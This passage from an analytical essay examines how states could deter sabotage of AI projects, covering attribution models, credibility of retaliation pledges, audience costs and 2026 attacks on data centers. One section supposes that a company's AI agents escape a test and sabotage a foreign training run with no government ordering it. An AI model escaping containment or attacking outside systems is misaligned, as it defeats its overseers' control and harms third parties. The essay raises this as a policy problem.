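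Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence reliable. A state under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming and knows who launched them. Enough of its weapons will survive for it to hit back, and the attacker can't stop them. Both sides understand this in advance. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI attacks to be much harder to attribute, because an advanced system could imitate another country's communication patterns, coding style and methods. They also think it unclear whether a victim could still counterattack, since nobody knows what defenses future AI attacks might break.

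The doubt about counterattacks matters less for a retaliation pledge, because spoiling a training run doesn't affect American missiles, bombers or economic sanctions. An attacker would need extraordinary AI of its own to disable those, and attackers usually turn to sabotage because they are behind in AI.

The attribution problem is more serious, because the pledge, unlike MAIM, requires knowing who carried out the attack. A state that misidentified the attacker could retaliate against the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney nevertheless list a commitment to "massive retaliation" among the United States' alternatives, though they call it risky.

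### How one attacker gives cover to another

The usual way to account for uncertain attribution is to multiply the punishment by the chance of naming the right culprit, as in the four stages above. Baliga and colleagues show that this is incomplete, because each potential attacker also considers how suspicious the others look.

Their model has one defender and several potential attackers, of which at most one has an opportunity to attack at any time. A country with that opportunity attacks if its gain would exceed the additional retaliation it expects for attacking. The defender can't see whether anyone attacked, or who did. It sees only a signal, which may be nothing unusual or evidence that points more or less strongly at someone.

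From this the defender calculates β, the probability that a given country is guilty. Retaliating brings the defender a benefit of y, minus a loss of 1 if the country is innocent. The defender therefore retaliates when β is greater than 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it has to be more than 75% sure that the country is guilty.

The calculation of β is simple:

β for China = Chinese attacks that would produce this evidence ÷ all attacks and faults that would produce it

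Suppose 20 training runs have failed in similar ways (the numbers here are invented). China sabotaged 16, Russia sabotaged 2, and the other 2 failed because of faults. The United States can't tell the cases apart but knows these rates. When another run fails in the same way, the United States is 80% sure that China is responsible, so it retaliates.

Now suppose that Russia becomes more aggressive and sabotages 8 runs. China is responsible for 16 out of 26, or 62%, so the United States no longer retaliates against it. China has done nothing differently, but it can now attack more safely. If it attacks more, Russia becomes less suspect. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that when one party does more of something, the others have more reason to do it too.

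The process doesn't continue without limit, because suspicion depends mainly on how often countries attack relative to each other. If China and Russia both doubled their attacks, China would be responsible for 32 of 50 cases, or 64%. It would be slightly more suspect than before because faults would make up a smaller share of the cases. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always settles at a single set of attack rates.

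This makes it risky to deal with each rival separately. If the United States watched only China, other countries could attack without much fear, and their attacks would make China harder to blame.

### When better evidence leads to more attacks

In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, because it makes every remaining signal more convincing. If the developer eliminated the two faults in the first example, the United States would be 89% sure that China was responsible. Detecting more attacks also always helps if the defender can identify the newly detected attackers.

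If it can't, better detection may backfire. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical Iran that faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. One kind of evidence makes it 76% sure that Israel is guilty, and another kind can come only from a Saudi attack, so Iran retaliates in both cases. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

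Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but they look like Saudi ones. The evidence that used to identify Saudi Arabia is now ambiguous, so Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Saudi attacks become so common that when the evidence points to Israel, the probability that Israel attacked also falls below 75%. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can. An AI developer could cause the same problem by installing monitoring that detects tampering but doesn't identify who did it.

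Looking for certainty can also backfire. In another example, the United States sometimes retaliates against North Korea for attacks from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that they can find in a quarter of its attacks. They are sure North Korea is responsible when they find the code, but when they don't, they become more inclined to think that the apparent attack was a false alarm. North Korea takes advantage of this doubt, and its attack rate rises to a third.

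### What the model implies for a pledge

In the model, a defender suffers fewer attacks if it is more willing to retaliate or gains a more destructive weapon, so harsher retaliation does not backfire in general. Gaining a weaker weapon can increase attacks, because the defender will be tempted to use it in doubtful cases that would otherwise have brought a stronger response. Committing in advance also reduces attacks, which is a point in favour of a retaliation pledge.

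A policy of retaliating more after every signal can go wrong. In one example, the defender receives either weak or strong evidence of an attack. Without a commitment, it retaliates half the time in both cases. The best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. The threat to retaliate after strong evidence prevents many attacks, so weak evidence becomes more likely to be a false alarm, and acting on it would mostly punish the innocent.

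For the spoiled training run, this favours a pledge that applies when the United States has, for example, intercepted the attackers' orders, but not merely because a run failed while someone in China was probing the network. Baliga and colleagues are also wary of Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, and weaker still for a country with China's reputation, because attackers prefer to imitate countries that are aggressive and easy to identify.

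The model also implies that the defender gains most by threatening countries that are close to deciding against an attack and whose attacks it can recognise. The worried state from the earlier example fits this description much better than the desperate one. This is a reason not to aim the pledge at a country just because it is the most hostile.

These results assume that the defender wants to retaliate once it is sure enough and that a mistake does a fixed amount of harm, although hitting an innocent nuclear power could start a war. The finding that a more destructive weapon always helps therefore doesn't account for escalation. In an article for a general audience, *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, the same three scholars warn that hitting back hard after every cyberattack could lead to a catastrophic conflict. They argue that the United States should accept that it can't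 deter every attack.

### Attacks that no government ordered

In the model, every attacker weighs the benefits of an attack against the risk of retaliation. But an AI company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) might break into outside systems without orders from any government.

Suppose a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test and spoiled an American training run. The evidence would correctly point to Chinese software on Chinese servers, even though nobody in Beijing had ordered an attack. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a victim should punish when a swarm with no clear operator attacks it. Even if the agents had an operator, the company might need time to find out they were its own, and a government committed to retaliating within days could act before then. Beijing's denial would also sound the same as one from a government that had ordered the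 attack.

Such accidents would also make it harder to blame governments for deliberate attacks, and threatening governments does little to deter stray agents. If these agents spoil 6 runs in addition to the original 20, China's share falls from 80% to 62%, the same drop as when Russia became more aggressive. A state could even disguise its own sabotage as an escape.

The United States could word its pledge to cover any attack by a company under a rival's jurisdiction. This would give China a strong reason to supervise its AI developers, but it would also commit the United States to punishing China for an accident. If China adopted the same wording, the United States would face retaliation whenever an American company's agents damaged a Chinese project.

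## Making the threat believable

Even if the United States were certain that China had destroyed an American data center, it might decide that retaliating was not worth the risk of war. If Chinese leaders expect that decision, a pledge to retaliate will not deter them.

### The retaliation game

A game with two moves can represent the problem. China decides whether to attack, and if it does, the United States decides whether to retaliate. The numbers below are invented and show what each side gains or loses compared with no attack. China is the worried state from the earlier example, which gains 10 if it attacks without retaliation and loses 40 if the United States retaliates.

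| Outcome | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −20 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −30 | −35 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting from the last move, a method called backward induction. Once China has attacked, the United States loses 20 if it does nothing and 35 if it retaliates, so it does nothing. China can predict this, so it expects to gain 10 by attacking and 0 by holding back, and it attacks.

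Another pair of plans looks stable. The United States plans to retaliate, China plans not to attack, and neither can do better by changing only its own plan. The United States loses nothing by planning to retaliate as long as China never attacks. But China would have to believe that the United States, once attacked, would choose to lose 35 when it could lose 20. The economist Reinhard Selten excluded such cases by requiring that every step of a plan be worth taking if the players reach it, even if they expect never to do so, a requirement known as subgame perfection. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the same test to a country's commitments, although they note that a rival may believe a commitment that fails it.

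Some threats are credible without a prior commitment. A government might retaliate out of anger or to discourage attacks on its other data centers. If those motives were worth more than 15 to the United States, it would retaliate without having promised to. Otherwise, it has to change the game before the attack by making inaction worse for itself, making retaliation less harmful to itself, or giving up the choice altogether.

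### Promising retaliation in public

A president can make inaction more painful by publicly promising to retaliate. Suppose breaking that promise would add 10 to the United States' loss from doing nothing after an attack, bringing it to 30. That is still less than the 35 it would lose by retaliating, so China attacks anyway, and the United States ends up worse off than if it had promised nothing. The promise makes the threat believable only if breaking it would add more than 15.

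This assumes China knows exactly how much the United States would lose by retaliating. If China thinks the extra loss could be anything from 0 to 30, with every value equally likely, a penalty of 10 for breaking the promise gives a 33% chance of retaliation. That is enough to deter the worried state, which needs only 25%, but a penalty of 5 gives 17%, which is too low. The desperate state, facing retaliation that would make it lose 60, is deterred only if the chance is above 83%, so the penalty has to be above 25, even if the harsher retaliation adds nothing to the United States' own loss.

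Political scientists call the domestic part of this penalty "audience costs", which a leader incurs by making a threat and then backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who doesn't care much about the dispute will back down early, so each side gradually learns how willing the other is to fight. Audience costs can also give leaders a reason to fight that they didn't have at the start.

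Fearon's later paper, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), compares this "tying hands" with "sinking costs", which means paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops. A leader whose hands are tied is penalised only if he backs down, so he loses nothing if the threat works. A leader who sinks costs has spent the money whatever happens, but can still back down without losing more. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, though this carries a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff, and Fearon finds it puzzling that real leaders sometimes do.

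Under this model, a retaliation pledge faces two difficulties. If audience costs build up during a public confrontation, a promise made years before an attack may add little credibility until a crisis begins. Voters also have to know that the president broke the promise. If China quietly spoils a training run and only the developer and a few officials find out, the president can choose not to retaliate without losing support at home.

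Strong audience costs may also make a country more assertive. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimate each country's audience costs from a model of repeated disputes. They find that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because it expects to stand firm and its opponent to back down. Similarly, the United States might push harder in AI if it trusted its own pledge to retaliate.

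### Survey experiments on empty threats

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. In survey experiments, he randomly assigned respondents to read about a president who threatened to use force and then backed down, or about one who never made the threat. The difference in approval between the two groups measured the audience cost of the empty threat. Approval was lower for the president who backed down under a wide range of conditions, and the gap was larger if he had escalated further first. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention his inconsistency, the damage to the country's credibility, or his incompetence.

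This comparison mixes two reasons for disapproval. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, point out that some people dislike a president for threatening force, whether or not he follows through. They call this a belligerence cost. It deters presidents from making threats but gives them no reason to carry one out, since people who disliked the threat won't be happier with a war. Kertzer and Brutger separated the two reactions in their own experiment and concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. They also found that the pattern varies considerably with a leader's constituency, so the same pledge could bind one president much more than the next.

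In the game, disapproval of inconsistency adds to the penalty for doing nothing, but disapproval of belligerence doesn't, because the threat has already provoked it by the time China attacks. If the total penalty for an empty threat is 20 but 8 of it is for belligerence, only 12 counts towards retaliation. That is less than the 15 needed, so the pledge fails.

Voters may also punish a president for the war that follows retaliation. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager objects that Tomz did not compare the support a leader loses by backing down with the support lost by fighting, which leaves open whether a democratic leader's threat is believable. A president who would lose ten points of approval by doing nothing and twenty by going to war still has a political reason to do nothing.

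Other experiments give conflicting evidence about what voters judge. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a 2019 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, summarises research co-authored by Nicholas Sambanis. It found that people care more about whether a leader seems competent than about how well he manages the country's reputation. A president who could present restraint as good judgement might therefore escape punishment, but partisan loyalty doesn't seem to guarantee that he will. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment conducted during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump.

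### What happened to leaders who backed down

Survey respondents read about a broken threat in isolation, whereas voters in a real crisis hear about it along with everything else that is happening. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, therefore looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They chose the cases most likely to support the theory, such as those with a clear ultimatum or a public debate about national honour. They found hardly any evidence that leaders suffered politically for inconsistency itself, and no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to use it.

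The Suez crisis of 1956 is their clearest example of a threat that failed without hurting the leaders who made it. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal, and Israel later invaded Egypt under a secret arrangement with Britain and France. Britain and France then gave both sides 12 hours to withdraw from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but agreed to a cease-fire within days when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

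The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, suffered little for abandoning his threat against Egypt because, as polls show, voters had never liked it. In September, 49% of Britons opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops and 34% supported it. In the first days of November, 44% thought military action was wrong and 37% approved. After the cease-fire, 53% agreed with how Eden had handled the crisis. He resigned in January because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

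The public did punish Jimmy Carter after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in November 1979. But Snyder and Borghard argue that it punished him for weakness in general, because the public had turned hawkish before he did. In late November, 70% of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By January, 58% said that Carter should have taken stronger action. In March, 45% favoured doing whatever was necessary, including military action, and 44% disagreed. Carter threatened force in April, after this change. A rescue attempt failed, he used no further force, and he lost the election that autumn.

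Leaders also avoid threats that would bind them. In an older study of twentieth-century crises, which Snyder and Borghard cite, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Governments usually left the time, place and nature of their response vague, and when they issued a clear ultimatum, they had nearly always decided to fight anyway. Leaders who wanted to back down could say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had meant, or that circumstances had changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua when it learned that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. After the sabotage of an AI project, a president could back down by saying that the evidence against China was not strong enough.

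Snyder and Borghard's finding is limited evidence against a retaliation pledge because they studied threats made during crises, not commitments made well in advance. When an advance commitment works, no attack occurs, so historians have no event to observe. At Suez, Britain and France were threatening to seize the canal from Egypt. A public that rejects that kind of seizure might still demand a response to an attack on its own country.

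But their evidence suggests that a pledge adds little to what the public already wants. A president has a reason to act without a promise if voters want China punished, and a promise is unlikely to change voters' minds if they don't. China may also not notice the audience costs. Snyder and Borghard found no sign that Nasser considered them during the Suez crisis, and footage of a huge antiwar rally in London persuaded him to drop his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. Eden had to answer to the British public, which made his threat less believable.

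### Forces, money and tripwires

A government can also prepare to retaliate before anyone attacks, for example by moving missiles within range of Chinese data centers, training a cyber unit to disable those data centers, or drafting sanctions and stockpiling the imports that China would cut off in return. By itself, the money spent can only show beforehand that the government cares about sabotage, because a government that did not care would be less likely to spend it. It does not change the government's choice after an attack, since retaliating would not recover the money.

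Preparation changes the game more directly when it reduces the loss from retaliating. Suppose a state would lose 10 by breaking its promise to retaliate. That is too little to make it retaliate if doing so means an extra loss of 15, but enough if stockpiles reduce that loss to 8. This favours preparations specific to attacks on AI projects. China already knows that the United States has missiles, and it would learn little from one more aircraft carrier about whether a president would use force over a data center.

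Patell and Guest describe a weakness in costly signals that they call the "type shift problem". Officials and their aims change, but the usual models assume that a state's intentions stay fixed. Patell and Guest write about American promises not to crush other countries, but the problem applies equally to threats. One president could spend billions to show that the United States would retaliate, and China might wait for a successor who saw no reason to retaliate.

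A tripwire ensures that an attack would kill people whose deaths a government would find it hard not to respond to. The American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War was far too small to stop a Soviet invasion, but the Soviet Union could not take the city without killing American soldiers, which made the United States more likely to fight. A government could create a tripwire for an AI project by stationing soldiers at the data center, or by giving allies a share in it so that an attack would harm them too.

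Tripwires don't always bind a government to fight. A truck bomb killed 241 American service members in Beirut in 1983, and the United States withdrew its marines a few months later. Tripwires are also badly suited to cyberattacks, because an attacker can corrupt a training run without harming any guards. Stationing troops in a data center, or running military systems there, could also give an enemy a reason to attack it. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified their March attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf by saying that the facilities supported enemy intelligence work.

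### Automatic and delegated retaliation

The threat would be most believable if the United States could no longer decide against carrying it out. In the game, this removes the American move, so an attack always leads to retaliation and China chooses between 0 and −30. Thomas Schelling illustrated this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver sees the other throw his steering wheel out of the window, he knows he must swerve to avoid a crash.

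The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, a system it put into service in the 1980s so that it could still retaliate if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. The leaders would activate it in a crisis. If the system then lost contact with the high command and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Perimeter was not fully automatic, because the crew still had to decide whether to launch the rockets.

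The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it cannot have added much to deterrence. An enemy who doesn't know about the system has no extra reason to hold back. Perimeter's main value was probably that it let Soviet leaders wait to see whether a warning of attack was real, because they could still retaliate after the missiles landed.

An automatic response to sabotage would need a reliable trigger, and a failed training run is a less clear sign of attack than a nuclear explosion on one's own territory. If 2 of every 20 failures were due to faults, as in the earlier example, a system that responded to every failure would punish an innocent country one time in ten. A missile strike on a data center would be a much safer trigger, though the system would still have to identify who fired the missile.

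Delegating the decision makes the threat more believable if the person who decides would be more willing to retaliate than the president. The president could authorise a military commander in advance to disable the network behind an attack, or Congress could pass a law imposing sanctions on any country found to have sabotaged an American AI project. But the president could still take back the commander's authority, and American sanctions laws usually let the president waive the penalties. Somebody also has to officially find that China was responsible, and an administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation could delay that finding by continuing to investigate.

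### Threats that leave something to chance

Some acts of retaliation would be so disastrous that no sane leader would order them. Schelling proposed threatening an increased risk of disaster instead of disaster itself. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The American blockade of Cuba in 1962 did little direct harm to the Soviet Union, but once American and Soviet ships were close together, a mistake by either crew might have started a war that neither government wanted.

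Suppose that each side would lose 200 in a full war. The United States would not start one to avoid a penalty of 15 for breaking its promise to retaliate, but it might take a step that carried a 6% chance of war, because its expected loss would be only 12. China's expected loss would also be 12, which is more than the 10 it would gain by attacking. The risk has to be between 5% and 7.5%, because below that range China would attack, and above it the United States would rather break its promise.

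If war would be equally bad for both countries, this kind of threat works only when the United States would lose more by doing nothing than China would gain by attacking. Against the desperate state, which gains 50, the risk of war would have to exceed 25%, and the United States would accept that only if it would lose more than 50 by doing nothing. The threat also requires a risk that neither government can fully control, because if American leaders could stop the confrontation whenever they liked, China would expect them to stop it before it led to war. A retaliatory cyberattack that might spread beyond its target creates such a risk, but the United States could not be sure of keeping it below 7.5%.

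### A menu of smaller responses

Making a threat milder can also make it more believable. Suppose the United States would lose 5 by imposing sanctions, and China would lose 15. If the United States would lose 10 by breaking its promise to retaliate, that was too little to make severe retaliation worthwhile, but it is more than the 5 it would lose by imposing sanctions. China would then expect to lose 15 for a gain of 10, so the worried state would hold back, but the desperate state would not.

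The United States could prepare a range of such responses. For a minor intrusion, it might expel diplomats or charge the hackers in court. For a ruined training run, it might impose sanctions, restrict exports or disrupt a Chinese project. It would reserve military force for strikes that destroyed data centers or killed people. This reflects a lesson from the 1950s, when the Eisenhower administration relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. Critics doubted that the United States would destroy Soviet cities over a small act of aggression, and the Kennedy administration wanted more choices between doing nothing and all-out nuclear war.

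MIRI suggests that a ladder of increasingly severe actions might help a state convince its rival that it is willing to carry out a threat, since the state can show its determination one step at a time. MIRI is writing about states that threaten sabotage, but a state threatening to retaliate for sabotage could do the same.

A menu also makes it easier to avoid the severe responses. One excuse that Snyder and Borghard list is that a government has already carried out its threat through some minor gesture, such as boycotting the opponent's Olympics. A president with ten possible responses can choose the mildest and announce that the United States has kept its word. Setting a minimum response for each kind of attack would make this harder, but it would also show China the least severe punishment it would face for each one. A rich country might accept sanctions to delay American superintelligence.

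### Whether voters would defend a data center

At the midterm elections in November 2026, American voters backed restrictions on data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, including five outright bans and 12 partial ones. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) reports these figures from the election research group Ballotpedia. Later that month, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to strike American-owned data centers in the Middle East if the United States resumed military action against Iran. Some social media users responded by suggesting data centers in Texas, Arizona, Ohio and Louisiana as targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers*.

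The jokes are weak evidence about how Americans would react to an attack. Nobody has verified who posted them, and the ballot contests were about electricity bills, water, noise and land. People who vote against a data center in their town may be furious if a foreign government bombs one, especially if workers die. But a cyberattack that kills nobody and deprives a technology company of three weeks of computing might not anger many voters, and the pledge most depends on their support after that kind of attack.

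Private ownership makes the American reaction to sabotage harder to predict. A foreign government such as China could attack a company in order to hurt the United States, but American voters may see the loss as something for the company's shareholders and insurers to deal with. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Iran drew a similar connection in 2026, when it named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets in the Gulf, alongside the defense contractor Boeing, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026).

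Voters would be even less likely to expect their government to defend an American company's data center on foreign soil. The attack would violate another country's territory, and that country might prefer a quiet settlement to a war fought on its behalf. The host would also suffer much of the damage. According to IBTimes UK, experts who discussed Rezaei's threat with CNN doubted his claim that such strikes could wreck the American economy, but thought they could do considerable financial harm to the Gulf states. The News International reports that countries give data centers a lower priority in their defenses than oil refineries or desalination plants. An attacker might therefore reasonably doubt that a government would go to war over one.

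The United States would have to specify whether its pledge covered American-owned data centers abroad. If it covered only data centers on American soil, China could attack American projects in the Gulf without triggering it. If it covered every American-owned data center in the world, the United States would be promising a severe response in places where it has less at stake, and failing to retaliate there could make the pledge less believable for sites at home.

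### What governments have declared

By late 2026, governments had threatened data centers and struck them in retaliation, but threatening to attack someone else's data center is different from pledging to defend one's own. Rezaei threatened data centers to deter an American attack on Iran. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, reportedly in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities (Mint's *Decoded*, 2026). The strikes show a willingness to retaliate in kind during a war, but Mint does not describe any earlier promise to do so.

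Some governments have given data centers special legal status. *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield* (Jain, 2026) reports that India classes those that handle sensitive workloads as critical infrastructure. An attacker can infer from this that the government considers them important, but not how it would respond to an attack.

None of this reporting describes an official American or Chinese pledge to retaliate specifically for sabotage of AI projects. The closest statements are the general American nuclear policy on strategic attacks and the Global Times editorial, neither of which commits a government to retaliate for such sabotage.

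Either government could have made a pledge that the press did not report, whether in a military document that attracted little attention or through an official who delivered it privately. A private warning can deter, since only the potential attacker needs to hear it. But voters cannot punish a president for breaking a promise they never heard, so the warning would have to be credible for some other reason.

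## What happened after attacks on data centers and nuclear programs

There is no formal pledge to study, so the closest evidence comes from the 2026 attacks on data centers and several decades of attacks on nuclear programs. The relevant questions in each case are whether the victim threatened retaliation beforehand, whether and how severely it retaliated, and whether the attacks then stopped.

### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

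The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A nearby explosion damaged a third AWS data center, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

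AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centers, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. They damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Two days later AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In April, Bahrain lost a second zone and the whole region went offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then.

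The US government had made no widely reported promise to retaliate for attacks on these sites. It is hard to say whether it did retaliate, because it was already bombing Iran. On 11 March a missile destroyed the digital security center of Sepah Bank in Tehran, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). The Asia Society, an American policy institute, attributes the strike to the United States and Israel, but says the motive was the bank's alleged ties to Iran's military, not the damage to Amazon.

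A threat of retaliation has little force against a country that is already under attack, because only harm that the country would otherwise have avoided can deter it. Iran had been under bombardment for a day when it hit Amazon, so it may have expected to suffer little more as a result. In peacetime, a missile strike on a data center could start a war, and the attacker would have much more to lose.

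### Iran's threats to retaliate

Iran saw its strikes on Amazon as retaliation, but the American and Israeli attacks continued for another five weeks.

During those weeks Iran began to announce what it would hit. After the strike on Sepah Bank, Iran's military command threatened economic and banking targets linked to the United States and Israel (ARY News, *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel*, 2026). Two days later a drone attack on Dubai's financial center did minor damage to one building (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

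The Revolutionary Guards issued a much more precise threat on 31 March. They said that, starting at 8 p.m. the next day, they would hit a facility belonging to one of 18 companies on a published list, most of them American technology firms, for every assassination in Iran. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reports that the Guards told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre to evacuate.

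On 1 April an Iranian strike again damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, although Amazon was not on the list, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Facilities in Bahrain Hit Again as Iran Follows Through on Threat*, which cites the Financial Times. China Daily (2026) reports that the Guards said they acted because the United States and Israel had ignored their warning, and promised to punish more companies "more severely" if the attacks continued. The Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai.

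This threat met most of the standards strategists set for a pledge. It was public and had a stated trigger, and Iran began to carry it out within about a day. The attacks on Iran continued anyway. Rzeczpospolita's *Grozi nam „największy kryzys stulecia”. Poważne ostrzeżenie, „ucierpi każda rodzina* dates the ceasefire to 7 April. By then Iran had also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and the blockade probably put far more pressure on Washington than the damage to data centers did.

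Iran had attacked Amazon a month earlier, so the United States and Israel had good reason to believe the threat, and r in the earlier inequality was close to 1. But C was too low to deter them, because a damaged cloud facility in Bahrain was a small loss compared with what the two governments hoped to gain from the war.

Iran also threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, which La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA en cas de reprise* (2026) describes as a $30 billion project. No strike on the site has come to light. The most visible response to Iran's campaign has been protection. After the attacks, the UAE began revising its plans for a major AI data center project and is considering spreading out the facilities and building underground, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

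In a CNN interview published on 29 November, Iran's security chief, Rezaei, threatened to hit American-owned data centers if the war resumed. This is a clearer attempt at deterrence, because it concerns something the United States has not yet done. It followed a similar warning in mid-October that also covered undersea cables. Officials quoted by CNN said American forces could begin major operations within 96 hours of an order from President Trump, but no such order had been reported as of early December.

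If Trump never gives the order, Rezaei may say that his threat worked, but Trump has other reasons to hold back. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for Republican losses in the midterm elections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, and the average US diesel price has risen by about half since the war began. The threat may also be weaker than it sounds. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* notes that Gulf states have shown they can intercept Iranian missiles and drones, and that much of the American AI industry does not depend on the Middle East.

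### Russian and Ukrainian strikes on each other's data centers

Russia and Ukraine fought a full-scale war for more than four and a half years before data centers became regular targets. Art Jockey, a pro-war Russian blogger, described them as an informal red line, according to Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). If he is right, each side may have deterred the other without making a pledge. But Microsoft reported in 2022 that an early Russian missile strike targeted a Ukrainian government data center, so the line was never absolute. Both sides may also have preferred other targets, such as refineries and power stations.

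On 23 September 2026 a Russian attack damaged a Kyiv data center and disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. Two days later Russia hit another, whose owner kept its services running from backup sites. A strike on 26 September forced a third to shut down and interrupted several television channels. Russia's Defense Ministry said the data centers handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, and joked on social media about a mandatory "digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

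Ukraine's first public response was a decision to protect its data centers better. It made no widely reported threat before it struck back two weeks later.

| Date in October | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown at a site with two of the company's three supercomputers |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of service at the company's largest data center |
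| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown at the site of the third supercomputer |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Site still under construction; the bank said its services were unaffected |
| 18 | VK, near St Petersburg | VK said its services stayed up, but users reported disruptions |

*Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky as saying, "We always respond in kind." Ukraine hit the same type of target as Russia had, but the disruption in Russia was worse. Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers, and Russians had trouble paying for goods, ordering food and booking taxis. Parts of the system were still recovering more than a week later.

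Russia was more vulnerable than Ukraine partly because it requires companies to store data inside the country, whereas Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied countries. América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios* adds that Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but not three in four days. The supercomputers at the three sites run on American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia will struggle to replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, though Yandex has not disclosed whether the strikes damaged them.

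Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, told the Kyiv Independent that he thought the Russians had not expected the retaliation to go "that far, that fast". If he is right, a clear warning from Ukraine might have made Russia reconsider by giving it a better idea of what it stood to lose. But a warning would also have given Yandex time to move equipment and the army time to bring in air defenses. Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War thinks instead that Russia knew its data centers were the more vulnerable ones and accepted the risk, in which case a warning would have changed little.

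The retaliation did not visibly restrain either side in October. Zelensky said Russia was still attacking Ukrainian data centers when Ukraine responded, and Ukraine then extended its own campaign from Yandex to Sberbank and VK.

These strikes also show that a nuclear arsenal does little to protect data centers. In 2024 Russia had added massive air attacks across its border, including drone attacks, to the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, struck five Russian data centers in 11 days anyway. Russian ministers responded by discussing how to protect them, and a regional governor proposed moving data centers into disused open-pit mines.

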